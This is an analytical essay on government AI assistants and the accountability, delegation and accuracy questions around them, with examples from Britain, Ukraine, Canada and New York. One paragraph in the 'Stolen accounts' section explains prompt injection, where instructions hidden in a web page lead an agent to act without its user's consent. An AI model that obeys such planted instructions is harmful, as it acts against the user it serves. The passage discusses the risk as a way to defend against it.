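When GOV.UK Chat answers a question, the answer comes from the state. Under DSIT's terms and conditions, GDS manages the tool "on behalf of the Crown". An assistant that fills in an application has a second role, because it writes words that the applicant will present to the state as her own. A person with both roles would have a conflict of interest. In the common law of agency, someone who acts for both sides of a deal normally needs their informed consent.

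The conflict matters most when the rules are open to interpretation. If it is unclear whether a payment counts as income, an accountant will look for an interpretation that favours the client. An assistant run by a department will presumably apply the department's interpretation. That may be proper, but the applicant should know that no one acting for her has checked the form.

Suppose a ski instructor who earns £30,000 a year applies for a means-tested childcare grant through a government assistant. The application lists a lower income, she approves it, and the department overpays her. Either she has made a false statement or the government has made a mistake, and there are good arguments for both views.

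The applicant knows her income better than the department does, and she approved the number on the screen. If a friend or an accountant had filled in a paper form for her, she would still be responsible for what she signed. The department could hardly run a means-tested grant if any applicant could disown a figure by blaming the software, because some would do so dishonestly and the department would struggle to tell which.

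On the other side, the department chose the assistant for her, wrote its instructions and put its own name on it. That makes it less like the accountant and more like a clerk at a benefits counter who writes down her answers and hands her the form to sign. If the clerk writes £13,000 when she has said £30,000, the mistake is the clerk's, even if she should have spotted it. Her approval is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people readily accept confirmation messages out of habit. Only the department can see that the same error has turned up in several hundred other applications.

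Neither argument works for every wrong figure, because it matters how the figure got there.

Suppose first that she forgot her summer job and typed £22,000 herself. The assistant copied the number correctly, so the statement is hers, as it would be on a paper form. That could change if the assistant had asked "What does your job pay?", since a person with two jobs might answer truthfully and still leave out a quarter of her income. In that case, the department's question produced the error. Whoever judges this has to see the exact wording she saw, which a language model may have composed for that conversation alone.

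Next, suppose that she said "thirty thousand" and the software heard "thirteen thousand". The error began with the state. She may bear some responsibility for letting it through, since she had a chance to catch it, but that doesn't mean she lied. In Ukraine, people can already order an income certificate aloud. In 24 Канал's *Дія стає ближчою* (2026), Valeriia Koval, who writes as one of the team behind Diia, adds that people can also ask the assistant in the app to share a vehicle registration document or make an instant donation to the armed forces. Ordering the certificate aloud is fairly safe because the user doesn't have to dictate the income, but a benefit application is riskier.

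Mishearing also damages the evidence. If the department keeps only a transcript, "thirteen thousand" will appear there as the applicant's own words. An investigator who reads it will conclude that she gave a false figure, and she will have no evidence that she didn't. A department could keep the audio until the time for a challenge has passed, or ask people to type any number that affects a payment.

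The state's responsibility is clearest when the assistant infers a fact that nobody stated. For example, it might find a user's payslip for £1,000 from a quiet October, multiply by 12 and enter £12,000 as her annual income. She never gave a figure, so she can't check the entry against what she said. She may trust it because she assumes an official system took it from tax records. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar inference. It spread people's annual income evenly across the year, calculated debts from the averages and left people to disprove them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control.

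If the ski instructor noticed the £12,000, knew it was wrong and approved it because it meant a larger grant, she adopted a false statement and is responsible for it, whoever wrote it. In Great Britain, under section 112 of the Social Security Administration Act 1992, a person commits an offence if they make a statement they know to be false to obtain a benefit. Under section 71, the government can recover certain overpayments that result from a misrepresentation, whether or not it was fraudulent. An applicant could therefore be innocent of any offence and still owe the money, if a tribunal treated the assistant's figure as her misrepresentation. For Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, the government can recover an overpayment even when its own error caused it, so treating the figure as the state's mistake would clear her of blame, but she could still have to repay the money.

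Ukraine's ministry has tried to allocate responsibility by the autonomy of the system. Its April recommendations assign responsibility as follows:

- At level II, where a person approves almost every result, it lies with the user who confirms the action.
- At level III, where a person monitors the system and can step in, it lies with that supervisor. The ministry lists Diia.AI here.
- At level IV, where the system plans and carries out tasks of many steps but needs approval for risky or irreversible ones, the user bears full legal responsibility.

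Oddly, responsibility moves away from the user and then back as the system becomes more autonomous. This may be because the ministry defines a user as any person or organisation that interacts with an AI system, so the level IV user could be a company running an agent rather than a citizen chatting with one. Diia.AI's place at level III is good for citizens, since the supervisor presumably works for the state. But a parent who ticks a child's name and receives a certificate looks much more like the level II user who confirms. The ministry describes its levels as indicative, and the recommendations aren't law. *Delegate the routine to AI*, an English summary from the Ministry of Digital Transformation, says more simply that responsibility for the outcome "always rests with a human", but in the ski instructor's case it is hard to say which human that is.

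A fairer rule would consider both where the figure came from and what the applicant knew. She would be responsible for facts she gave in reply to a clear question, and for errors she noticed and did not correct. The department would be responsible for figures that its software transcribed incorrectly or inferred, unless it could show that she knew they were wrong. The department should bear this burden of proof because it designed the screen and keeps the logs.

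### When citizens send their own assistants

A citizen could also send a commercial assistant to a government website. The comparison with an accountant works much better here, because the citizen chooses the assistant, agrees to its maker's terms and gives it the task. If the assistant mistakenly hears "thirteen thousand" and submits that figure, the department has received a wrong statement from the applicant's side, and she may have a complaint against the company. The department would still share responsibility if, for example, its form labelled monthly and annual income so badly that people made the same mistake without any software.

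A commercial assistant isn't necessarily more loyal to the user, however. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, warns that companies may optimise agents for their own objectives, influenced by partnerships users don't know about. An assistant might steer someone to a paid application service when the official one is free. The DRCF also holds that existing law applies to AI agents, and that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation behind it.

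A citizen's permission doesn't oblige a website to let the assistant in. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) describes how this has played out in commerce. Amazon is suing Perplexity over a browser whose agent shops for its users. Perplexity says it acts with their permission, while Amazon argues that it breaks the site's access rules and puts customer data at risk. A US federal appeals court lifted an earlier order against Perplexity in August 2026, but the main dispute continues. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, has warned that customers who give agents their login details may be liable for what the agents do. This is a bank's view of its customers, not a ruling, but a department could easily take the same view of a citizen who shared a government password.

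Many government sites are hard for outside agents to use. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of 166 countries, compared how well chatbots described public services with how well agents could reach them. The agents looked for the page where a person can order a birth certificate, or a passport if that failed. Description scored higher than reach in every country, and the gap was no smaller in rich countries. The tests ran in March 2026, so newer models would probably get further. *RADAR* also notes that some of the barriers may be legitimate security controls. But a user whose agent runs into one learns only that the task didn't finish. If she then misses a deadline, she may not be able to show that she tried to meet it.

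Jordan and colleagues mention Diia.AI as an early example of a state moving towards services through agents. Yet Ukraine forbids citizens to use their own agents on the Diia portal. The rules are in the portal's regulation, which the Cabinet of Ministers approved as Resolution 1137 in 2019 and has amended several times. Resolution 693, an earlier amendment, let users get support from either a person or AI, according to 112.ua's *Cabinet allowed the use of artificial intelligence in «Diia»*. The later amendment that lowered the login age to 14 also provides for AI that gives information and makes services easier to obtain. UNN reports that the amendment bars users from using "automation tools (bots, scripts, etc.)" to enter, collect or process data on the portal.

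A draft for a related government website has almost the same wording and helps explain it. The site serves Ukraine's administrative service centres, where people apply for documents in person. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Зміни, що вносяться до Положення про Національну веб-платформу центрів надання адміністративних послуг* (2026) would give users of that site a right to use AI technologies and, a few lines later, a duty not to use bots or scripts. The state enterprise that runs the site would decide how AI works there, with the ministry's agreement. In context, the draft would let people use the state's AI on the site but no one else's.

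The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Пояснювальна записка до проєкту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, the note that accompanies the draft, justifies the prohibition on the grounds that automated tools can overload the system and threaten its stability. It doesn't discuss whether a citizen may delegate a task to software. If the same concern lies behind the rule for Diia, that rule is broader than it has to be, because an assistant ordering one certificate for one person puts no more load on the portal than the person would. Read literally, the rule might even cover a browser that fills in a saved address, or software that enters text for someone who can't use a keyboard.

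There are better arguments for keeping outside agents away from the portal. These agents may need the citizen's password, and the state can't inspect how they handle personal data. But the rule has a drawback that the note doesn't address. A Ukrainian who wants an AI system to complete a form on Diia can use only the one that belongs to the body receiving the form. The rule also doesn't settle what happens when someone breaks it. If a forbidden bot submits an accurate application that its user wanted, the portal's operator may have grounds to block the user's account, but the application isn't necessarily void.

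### Acting for someone else

Many people never use digital government services on their own. Jordan and colleagues note that people in poorer countries often rely on an accountant or an employee in an internet café. The carers and charity workers whom GDS interviewed for its prototypes do similar work in Britain. Helpers often sign in with the other person's password. The log then shows the account holder acting alone, and the helper can see and do everything the account holder can. The account holder has to change the password to end the arrangement.

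The law has long had better forms of delegation. In the United Kingdom, the benefits department can appoint someone to manage claims for a person who can't. The appointee signs the claim and may be responsible for an overpayment. In England and Wales, people can also choose an attorney in advance by making a lasting power of attorney, which, unlike an ordinary one, can continue after they lose mental capacity.

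Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person's capacity depends on the particular decision and the time. A man with dementia might be able to order a certificate but not to give up a benefit. Software permissions do not make this distinction. If he once told an assistant to renew everything automatically, it will go on renewing after he has stopped understanding what that means. A login cannot detect the change, because he may remember his password long after he has lost the ability to decide about his pension. A standing permission should therefore expire unless he, or someone with legal authority to act for him, renews it.

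Diia.AI already lets parents act for their children, and the government is extending the portal to people who represent organisations. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Пояснювальна записка до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України* states that the aim is to identify these representatives remotely and issue them with Diia.Signature. The change took effect through Resolution 890, adopted on 8 July 2026, and doesn't cover carers. *Аналіз постанови КМУ* (2026), from the Ukrainian research centre UCIPR, welcomes the change but argues that electronic representation of organisations still needs clear rules. A director's authority can end suddenly, so the portal has to check the director's current authority as well as their identity.

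### Recording delegated authority

A good record would separately identify the person represented, the human representative and the software. For example, if a daughter with power of attorney for her father asks an assistant to renew his parking permit, the record would list the father as the person represented, the daughter as his representative and the assistant as the software.

| Entry in the record | In this example | Why it matters |
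|---|---|---|
| Person represented | The father | The permit and the duties attached to it are his |
| Representative | The daughter, with a reference to the power of attorney | Staff can check that her authority is still valid |
| Software | The assistant's own identifier and version | An investigator can separate her actions from the assistant's |
| Scope | Renew this permit | The assistant can't touch his pension |
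| Time limit | Seven days | A forgotten permission lapses |
| Withdrawal | By the father or the daughter, at once | It stops further actions, though it doesn't undo the renewal |

The ministry's April recommendations support much of this. They give high priority to a unique identifier for each agent, a log of all its operations, and access limited to what the task requires. They rate only an emergency stop as more urgent.

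Technical standards exist for most of these entries. The most important is OAuth, a family of standards for giving software limited access without handing over a password. When the user approves a request, the software receives a token, a piece of data that grants the access. The token can specify what the software may do and when the permission ends, and the service can cancel it early. OAuth token exchange, added in 2020, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. In delegation, the token names both the user and whoever is acting for them, as the father's record requires, whereas in impersonation the receiving system can identify only the user.

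Blycha and colleagues list the standards that now exist alongside OAuth. These include the Model Context Protocol, which Diia.AI uses, and the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate with each other. SPIFFE and a related project, WIMSE, give a running program an identity that other programs can verify. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID manages such identities within an organisation.

According to Blycha and colleagues, these systems can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but they don't establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. In the father's case, for example, the daughter's token may still work after a court has cancelled her power of attorney, because the token and the legal document are in different systems. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties every AI agent to an identified legal person, and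 software that checks the applicable law each time the agent acts. This is more than a government's own assistant needs, because the department already knows who runs the software and who has logged in. The department mainly needs a live connection between the permission and the official register of powers of attorney, so that cancelling a power of attorney also cancels the permission.

### Stolen accounts

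A thief who has someone's phone and passcode can log in as that person. On an ordinary website, the thief still has to know which services exist and work through a form for each. An assistant that saves honest users this work saves the thief the same work. It can explain what the victim is entitled to and start the claim, and it may also fill in details the thief doesn't know, such as a tax number from an official record.

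An attacker may be able to misuse an agent without access to the user's account by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The agent may then follow those instructions while its real user is logged in. Authentication and authorisation both succeed, but the user has not consented to what the agent does. A commercial agent that reads the open web before visiting a government site is more exposed to prompt injection than an assistant limited to official material.

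Departments can reduce both risks by asking for fresh proof of identity before the most important transactions, such as changing the bank account that receives benefit payments, especially if the phone number changed recently. They should send notice of the change to the old number as well, since the thief probably controls the new one. The ministry also recommends cutting an agent's access to outside systems when its behaviour looks suspicious.

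After a theft, the log will show a valid login, the right permissions and an on-screen approval. A department that treats these as proof of consent will ask the victim to prove that she did not make a false declaration, which is very hard. It should instead look for evidence about the particular act, such as whether the request came from a device she had used before and where the money went.

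## How often official assistants are wrong, and whether people notice

Even when the right person has signed in and knows what they want, a government assistant can give them a wrong answer. Governments and outside testers have published a fair number of accuracy figures, nearly all for assistants that answer questions. The figures are hard to compare because the testers defined a correct answer differently.

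### GOV.UK Chat

GDS ran two public pilots before it released GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, using a test version of the GOV.UK app. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the latest accuracy was 90% across all topics, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark.

Staff checked only some of the 26,508 answers. They scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app, using a mix of subject experts and automated tools. GDS doesn't say whether the 90% figure comes from either sample or which model it applies to, although the app pilot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

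Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, so a reply that covers two parts of a three-part question fails. GDS says inaccurate answers are often incomplete in this way. But assessors judge answers against GOV.UK itself, so one that repeats an out-of-date page would pass. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria, but GDS has published only a single figure, so readers can't tell how many of the failed answers were false and how many were only incomplete.

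GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer. Leaving a question unanswered is probably less dangerous than answering it wrongly, since the person knows to look elsewhere.

Outside testers have been less impressed. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that works for people who can't afford tax advice, put a series of common tax questions to the assistant in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) suggests an accuracy below 90% on tax, but gives neither the number of questions nor a rate. Its three worked examples are more useful:

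- **Bank interest of £5,000.** Asked whether this required a tax return, the assistant correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income and mentioned other factors that might require one.
- **A house given to a sister.** The answer was that no capital gains tax would arise. In fact the tax system generally treats a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax.
- **A pension of £33,000.** The user asked whether to repay a winter heating payment, and the answer began with a plain no. That is right only if the pension and any other taxable income together stay within £35,000. The answer went on to suggest checking, but LITRG worries that people will stop at the first line.

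Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, tested the government's new AI chatbot for The Times. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, he asked whether a £1,000 rise on a £99,000 salary would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot said he would still be eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit, but the limit is £100,000. A parent earning exactly £100,000 may still qualify, so the chatbot could have been right about his eligibility, but a parent who believed its reason wouldn't expect to lose the support after another bonus. Neidle also asked about selling two MacBooks on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot based its answer on capital gains tax, which doesn't apply to a MacBook.

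A few questions picked by specialists can't refute the 90% figure, because specialists tend to ask about topics where they expect errors. But the answers do show what the errors look like. In the childcare and pension examples, the assistant left out a condition that changes the answer for some people, or mentioned it too late.

Missing sources explain only some of this. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the assistant draws on general guidance and not on the tax authority's more detailed manuals, but the childcare limit is in the general guidance. Adding sources also has a drawback, which *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes as a trade-off between coverage and trust. For that study, experts evaluated Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded Icelandic service that answers questions about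 the European Union, before its launch.

### Canada and New York

Canada has published more detail about its trials than Britain has. AI Answers, a federal assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, searches for and downloads current government pages for each question. The Government of Canada (2025) reported three trials in a blog post that it has since updated.

| Trial | Questions | Answers evaluated | Accuracy | Positive user feedback |
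|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to July 2025 | 1,763 | 800 | 94% | 88% |
| October to November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 | 95% | 77% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155 | 96.7% | 65% |

(The post also gives the evaluated share for the first trial as 13%, which would be about 230 answers, not 800.) Experts from the departments did most of the scoring. They also used a stricter category, "golden", for answers that were both fully correct and useful. In the second trial, 80.5% of answers met that standard, so about one in seven contained no outright error but still fell short of it.

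The evaluators also found mistakes in the government's own pages. The employment department, for example, found outdated instructions for submitting forms. An assistant that repeated those instructions would have matched its source but still given people the wrong instructions.

As accuracy rose over the three trials, positive feedback fell. The third trial covered harder topics, which may account for the drop, but satisfaction is still a poor substitute for checking the answers. Yet satisfaction is most of what the public knows about the newer version of Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) chatbot. The Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet, reports from internal records that 36.4% of users who gave feedback were satisfied. The same records include a target of 90% accuracy. Charlie's actual error rate could be higher or lower than the 10% the outlet infers from that target. The records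 also show that Charlie directed people to obsolete tax forms and wrongly told them they could still change direct deposit details by phone.

People who leave feedback may also differ from other users. The State of Indiana's *Ask Indiana AI Chatbot Feedback Analysis* (2026) covers 94 responses received over almost two years. About eight responses were junk. Of all 94, 41% were positive and 46% were negative. Comments on driving licences and permits were mixed to positive, while those on benefits were mostly negative.

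The best-known failure is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city launched in October 2023 to explain local rules to business owners. Reporters asked it questions and compared its answers with the law. The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that the chatbot wrongly said that restaurants could refuse cash, that employers could take workers' tips, and that no rules required employers to tell staff about schedule changes. The reporters were looking for errors and did not calculate an error rate.

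The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, conceded that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, listed it among possible budget savings, and a spokesperson confirmed to The Markup that the city planned to take it down (*Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). StateScoop reported that the city had not set a date. By then, the chatbot had remained available for almost two years after the first reports that it was advising businesses to break the law.

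### General chatbots on government questions

Many people will put the same questions to ChatGPT or a similar product. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this built at the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation. The researchers collected 2,781 GOV.UK pages and had a language model write 22,066 questions with expected answers, imitating the way people ask for advice on Reddit. They tested 11 models. Seven answered 7,355 of the questions, and the other four, all ChatGPT models, answered only 500. The oldest models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, date from 2024, and the newest, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Stronger models have since replaced them all.

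The scoring splits each answer into separate claims. Suppose the expected answer contains 10 facts, and a model makes 20 claims, of which the expected answer supports 10. Precision is 50%, because half of the claims are supported. Recall is 100%, because the number of supported claims equals the number of expected facts. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.67. The 10 extra claims lower the score even if they are true.

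The formula also counts supported claims without checking that each matches a different fact. An answer that states one fact twice and leaves out an income limit could still get full marks. The measure is therefore weak at detecting the kind of omission that Neidle found.

Average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model's median was higher than its average, because most answers were good and a minority were very poor. The models almost never declined to answer. Kimi K2 did so most often, in 1.4% of cases. Showing the models three sample answers made six of them more concise, but five of those six also scored worse.

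These results can't be transferred to GOV.UK Chat. The models answered from memory, without access to GOV.UK. A small language model marked the answers, and people checked samples of 100. GDS says its assistant scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for the comparison.

### Compared with human staff

Ian Murray, Britain's minister for digital government and data, told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". LBC's report of the remark contains no accuracy figure for British staff. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) contains one of the few careful measurements of staff accuracy.

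Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls and asked general questions about taxes and benefits. They also listened to a representative sample of recorded calls from the public, which included questions about the caller's own account.

| Subject | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | Recorded calls, account questions: accurate |
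|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

Press reports have quoted very different numbers from this audit. The Western Standard reported that staff were wrong up to 46% of the time, which fits the test calls on benefits and business taxes, but on individual taxes they were wrong 83% of the time. In its defence, the CRA reported 94% accuracy in its own reviews of calls and said that about 80% of calls concern a specific account. The CRA's briefing for a parliamentary hearing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), adds that the Auditor General confirmed the 94% figure. That is roughly true for individual taxes and benefits, but not for business taxes.

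The briefing also rightly describes 167 calls as a small sample. However, it describes them all as enquiries from individuals, when they covered three subjects. The 17% therefore comes from fewer than 167 calls and is less precise than it looks.

The auditors also rescored a sample of business calls that the agency had rated 100% accurate and complete. They judged 90% of the calls accurate and only 50% complete. GDS and the Canadian AI Answers team score their own products too, so outsiders should rescore a sample of the products' answers before anyone relies heavily on the published rates.

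In a small comparison, the auditors put six tax questions to Charlie, which answered two correctly, and to other public AI tools, which answered five. They tested an older version of Charlie, which CFJC Today (2025) describes as working from set scripts. Six questions are too few to measure accuracy well, since five correct answers out of six are statistically compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

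A good assistant can probably beat a badly performing call centre on general questions. It is much less clear that it can beat staff who have the caller's file open. A fair test would give the assistant and the staff the same cases and have the same people mark their answers.

### Why one accuracy rate says little about harm

A single error rate gives every question equal weight. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 questions, 9,000 from people in ordinary situations and 1,000 from people with complicated lives, such as those with two jobs or a grandchild to bring up. A wrong answer costs someone in the first group £5 on average, mostly in wasted time, and someone in the second £500, because more of their income depends on the rules. With these invented figures, an assistant that makes fewer errors overall can do more damage if more of its errors affect people with complicated lives.

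| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to 9,000 ordinary questions | 450 | 90 |
| Wrong answers to 1,000 complicated questions | 550 | 710 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Total loss | £277,250 | £355,450 |

A department that compared only the overall rates would choose B and increase the losses by 28%. Most users would be happy with the choice, since B almost never fails them.

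The pension answer in LITRG's test has this structure, since it is right for a pensioner with one source of income but may be wrong for one who also has rent or savings interest. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes a more serious error from the Open Data Institute's study, in an answer about Guardian's Allowance, a British payment for people raising a child whose parents have died. The answer, from the model GPT-OSS-20B, wrongly stated that a guardian could get the payment only if the child had died, and that receiving other benefits for the child ruled it out. Few people ask about this payment, so a model could get it wrong every time with little effect on its overall score.

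Departments should therefore publish accuracy by topic and by how serious a mistake would be, and make complicated cases a larger share of their tests than they are of real use. GDS could start with the questions it already has from its pilots.

### Who notices a wrong answer

GOV.UK Chat relies on its users to catch mistakes, and the *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) make them responsible for checking its answers. GDS found that people appreciated being able to check an answer at its source, but some may never have opened the links, and GDS hasn't said in its accounts of the pilots how often people did.

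The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears, and that they clicked a link inside the summary on only about 1% of visits. People have more reason to check an answer about their tax bill than one about a film, but a safeguard that needs most users to open a link is still unlikely to work.

Opening the link may not be enough either. In Canada's third trial, evaluators most often criticized the assistant for linking to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. In the second trial, some users apparently didn't scroll far enough to see the assistant's clarifying questions. Users like these will probably also miss a caveat in the fourth sentence of an answer.

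People are less likely to check an answer that is worded confidently. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and quoted in Computer Weekly, found that people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. An official logo presumably makes this more likely, although none of the tests of government assistants measured its effect. Majithia and colleagues suggest that long answers may also overwhelm people into trusting them, and would like assistants to answer "I don't know" more often.

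An AI label meant to make readers careful may partly reassure them. In a separate study of how to mark AI-written text, the Government of Canada (2025) showed people a passage with and without a label, and 68% trusted the labelled version more. However, the participants had chosen the style of label themselves, and the study was about disclosure, not errors.

A mistake is easy to notice when an assistant wrongly tells someone that he qualifies for a benefit, because he applies, the office refuses him, and he complains. But someone wrongly told that he doesn't qualify never applies, so the department has no application to examine and he has no reason to think that anything went wrong. The Guardian's Allowance answer could stop a grandparent who was entitled to the money from claiming it.

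This skews what a department learns from complaints. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells 500 people that they are eligible and another 500 that they aren't. If 80% of the first group apply, the department discovers 400 errors. If 5% of the second group check elsewhere, it discovers another 25. In 94% of these 425 errors, the assistant wrongly told people they were eligible. The department would naturally respond by making the assistant more cautious, which would wrongly discourage more eligible people, and it would rarely find out about those errors.

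A better policy is to require more certainty for a "no" than for a "yes". Before an assistant tells anyone they don't qualify, it should ask about the usual exceptions and offer the official eligibility check or the application form. The department can also have specialists review a random sample of negative answers from its logs. GDS already runs automated monitoring that flags possible problems for staff.

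Finding an error doesn't help the person who was misinformed unless someone tells them. The Canadian auditors found a call in which the CRA's own quality reviewer had spotted wrong information, but the agency did nothing to correct what the caller had been told. A call centre has a recording and often an account to link it to. If an assistant's logs are kept separate from people's identities to protect their privacy, the agency may have no way to contact the people it misinformed.

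### From answers to actions

None of these tests measured completed transactions, so none gives an error rate for them. The figures reported for Diia.AI include the number of users and certificates, but not how many certificates contained mistakes. Advani's study of false success comes closest to measuring this, but it used simulated customers.

A 90% score for answers can't substitute for the missing figure on transactions. An assessor can check an answer against the published guidance, but to check an address change they need to know what the tenant wanted, what the software sent and what the register now contains. Every sentence in the chat could be true even though the flat number is missing from the record. An assistant could also be poor at explaining tax but very reliable at issuing a certificate, because the facts for the certificate come straight from a register.

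In the Canadian call figures, staff answering questions about individual taxes were far more accurate about a caller's own account than about general rules, perhaps because the answer was often on the screen in front of them. On business taxes, they were less accurate about accounts than about general rules. Access to personal records could likewise make an assistant better at some tasks and worse at others, and it is hard to guess which.

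A department could measure the error rate directly without much difficulty by drawing a random sample of transactions that its system logged as successful, comparing each with the register, and asking the people concerned whether it was what they wanted. If it checked 300 and found no errors, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. The sample has to include people who never complained, since some of them will not know that anything is wrong.

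## Who bears the loss when someone relies on a wrong answer

Someone who acts on a wrong answer from an official assistant usually bears most of the loss. GOV.UK Chat's terms make users responsible for checking its answers. Under the GOV.UK app's terms, which also cover the assistant, GDS provides the app "as is" and accepts no liability for lost income, benefits or savings, even where its own negligence caused the loss. GDS also says that it doesn't publish advice on the app, and that users should consult a professional before acting on what they read.

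DSIT gave a different impression in its launch announcement. It promised "clear, reliable answers" that would remove the need to call helplines, and suggested that parents could save up to £8,000 through government-funded childcare. Few parents trying to save money on childcare will first pay an adviser to check the answer.

Uzbekistan takes a similar approach to Britain's. A notice on its public services portal, *Information on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the AI assistant's answers as advisory and makes users responsible for what they do with them.

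### What a disclaimer can do

In English law, a disclaimer can stop a duty of care from arising. In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the House of Lords held in 1963 that someone who gives careless advice can be liable for the financial loss it causes. But the bank won because it had given its opinion of a customer's finances "without responsibility". A disclaimer can also help a defendant later in a case, since a person who ignored a warning will struggle to show that relying on the answer was reasonable.

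Under the app's terms, GDS may still be liable for death or injury caused by its negligence, for fraudulent misrepresentation, and for anything else that the law doesn't let it exclude. The last category depends partly on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, under which an unfair notice doesn't bind a consumer. The Act's definition of a business includes the activities of government departments, so a claimant could argue that it is unfair to advertise answers as reliable and then disclaim all of them. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument about a free service.

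A disclaimer also can't settle questions that a statute assigns to someone else. For example, a tribunal deciding whether a taxpayer had a reasonable excuse for missing a deadline will treat the disclaimer as one fact among several.

Many people misunderstand disclaimers. The Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), asks a fixed series of questions and then gives an answer. A note below the answer states that the answer isn't written advice for the purposes of section 6404(f) of the tax code, which cancels a penalty if an IRS officer or employee gave the taxpayer wrong advice in reply to a specific written request. Cauble points out in *Disclaimers* that the note rules out only this automatic relief and doesn't mention the other ways a misled taxpayer can lose money.

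Cauble, a professor of tax law, surveyed 2,404 people in October 2023 about imaginary taxpayers whom IRS guidance had misled. In two scenarios where the tool's answer was too generous, 36% and 49% of respondents thought the taxpayer would escape penalties. In two where it was too strict, 56% and 48% wrongly thought she would get extra time to amend her return. The few respondents who mentioned the note disagreed about its effect. One thought it cleared the IRS of any responsibility, and another thought the taxpayer deserved relief despite it. A third asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?" Cauble answers that people may still reach the right conclusion more often with the guidance than without it, though perhaps not on questions that depend heavily on individual facts.

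### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, but linked to a page where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

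Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

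Moffatt won for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on, causing them a loss. The tribunal awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The same claim has five elements against any defendant, and several of them are harder to prove against a government.

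| Element | Air Canada | A government assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | The airline owed one to its customer | A court may find none where a public body only gives general information |
| False or misleading statement | The 90-day answer was wrong | Much the same |
| Negligence | The airline took too little care to keep the chatbot accurate | The department can point to its testing and monitoring |
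| Reasonable reliance | Customers needn't check one part of a website against another | Users accepted terms that told them to check |
| Loss | The discount Moffatt missed | Tax that was due anyway may not count as a loss |

Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline from liability. Other courts also don't have to follow the ruling.

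The table also omits the biggest difference, which is whether the organization is free to honor the wrong answer. Air Canada could have given Moffatt the discount because it set its own fares. A tax official usually can't reduce a bill to match a wrong answer, because the legislature decides what people owe.

### Claims against the United States

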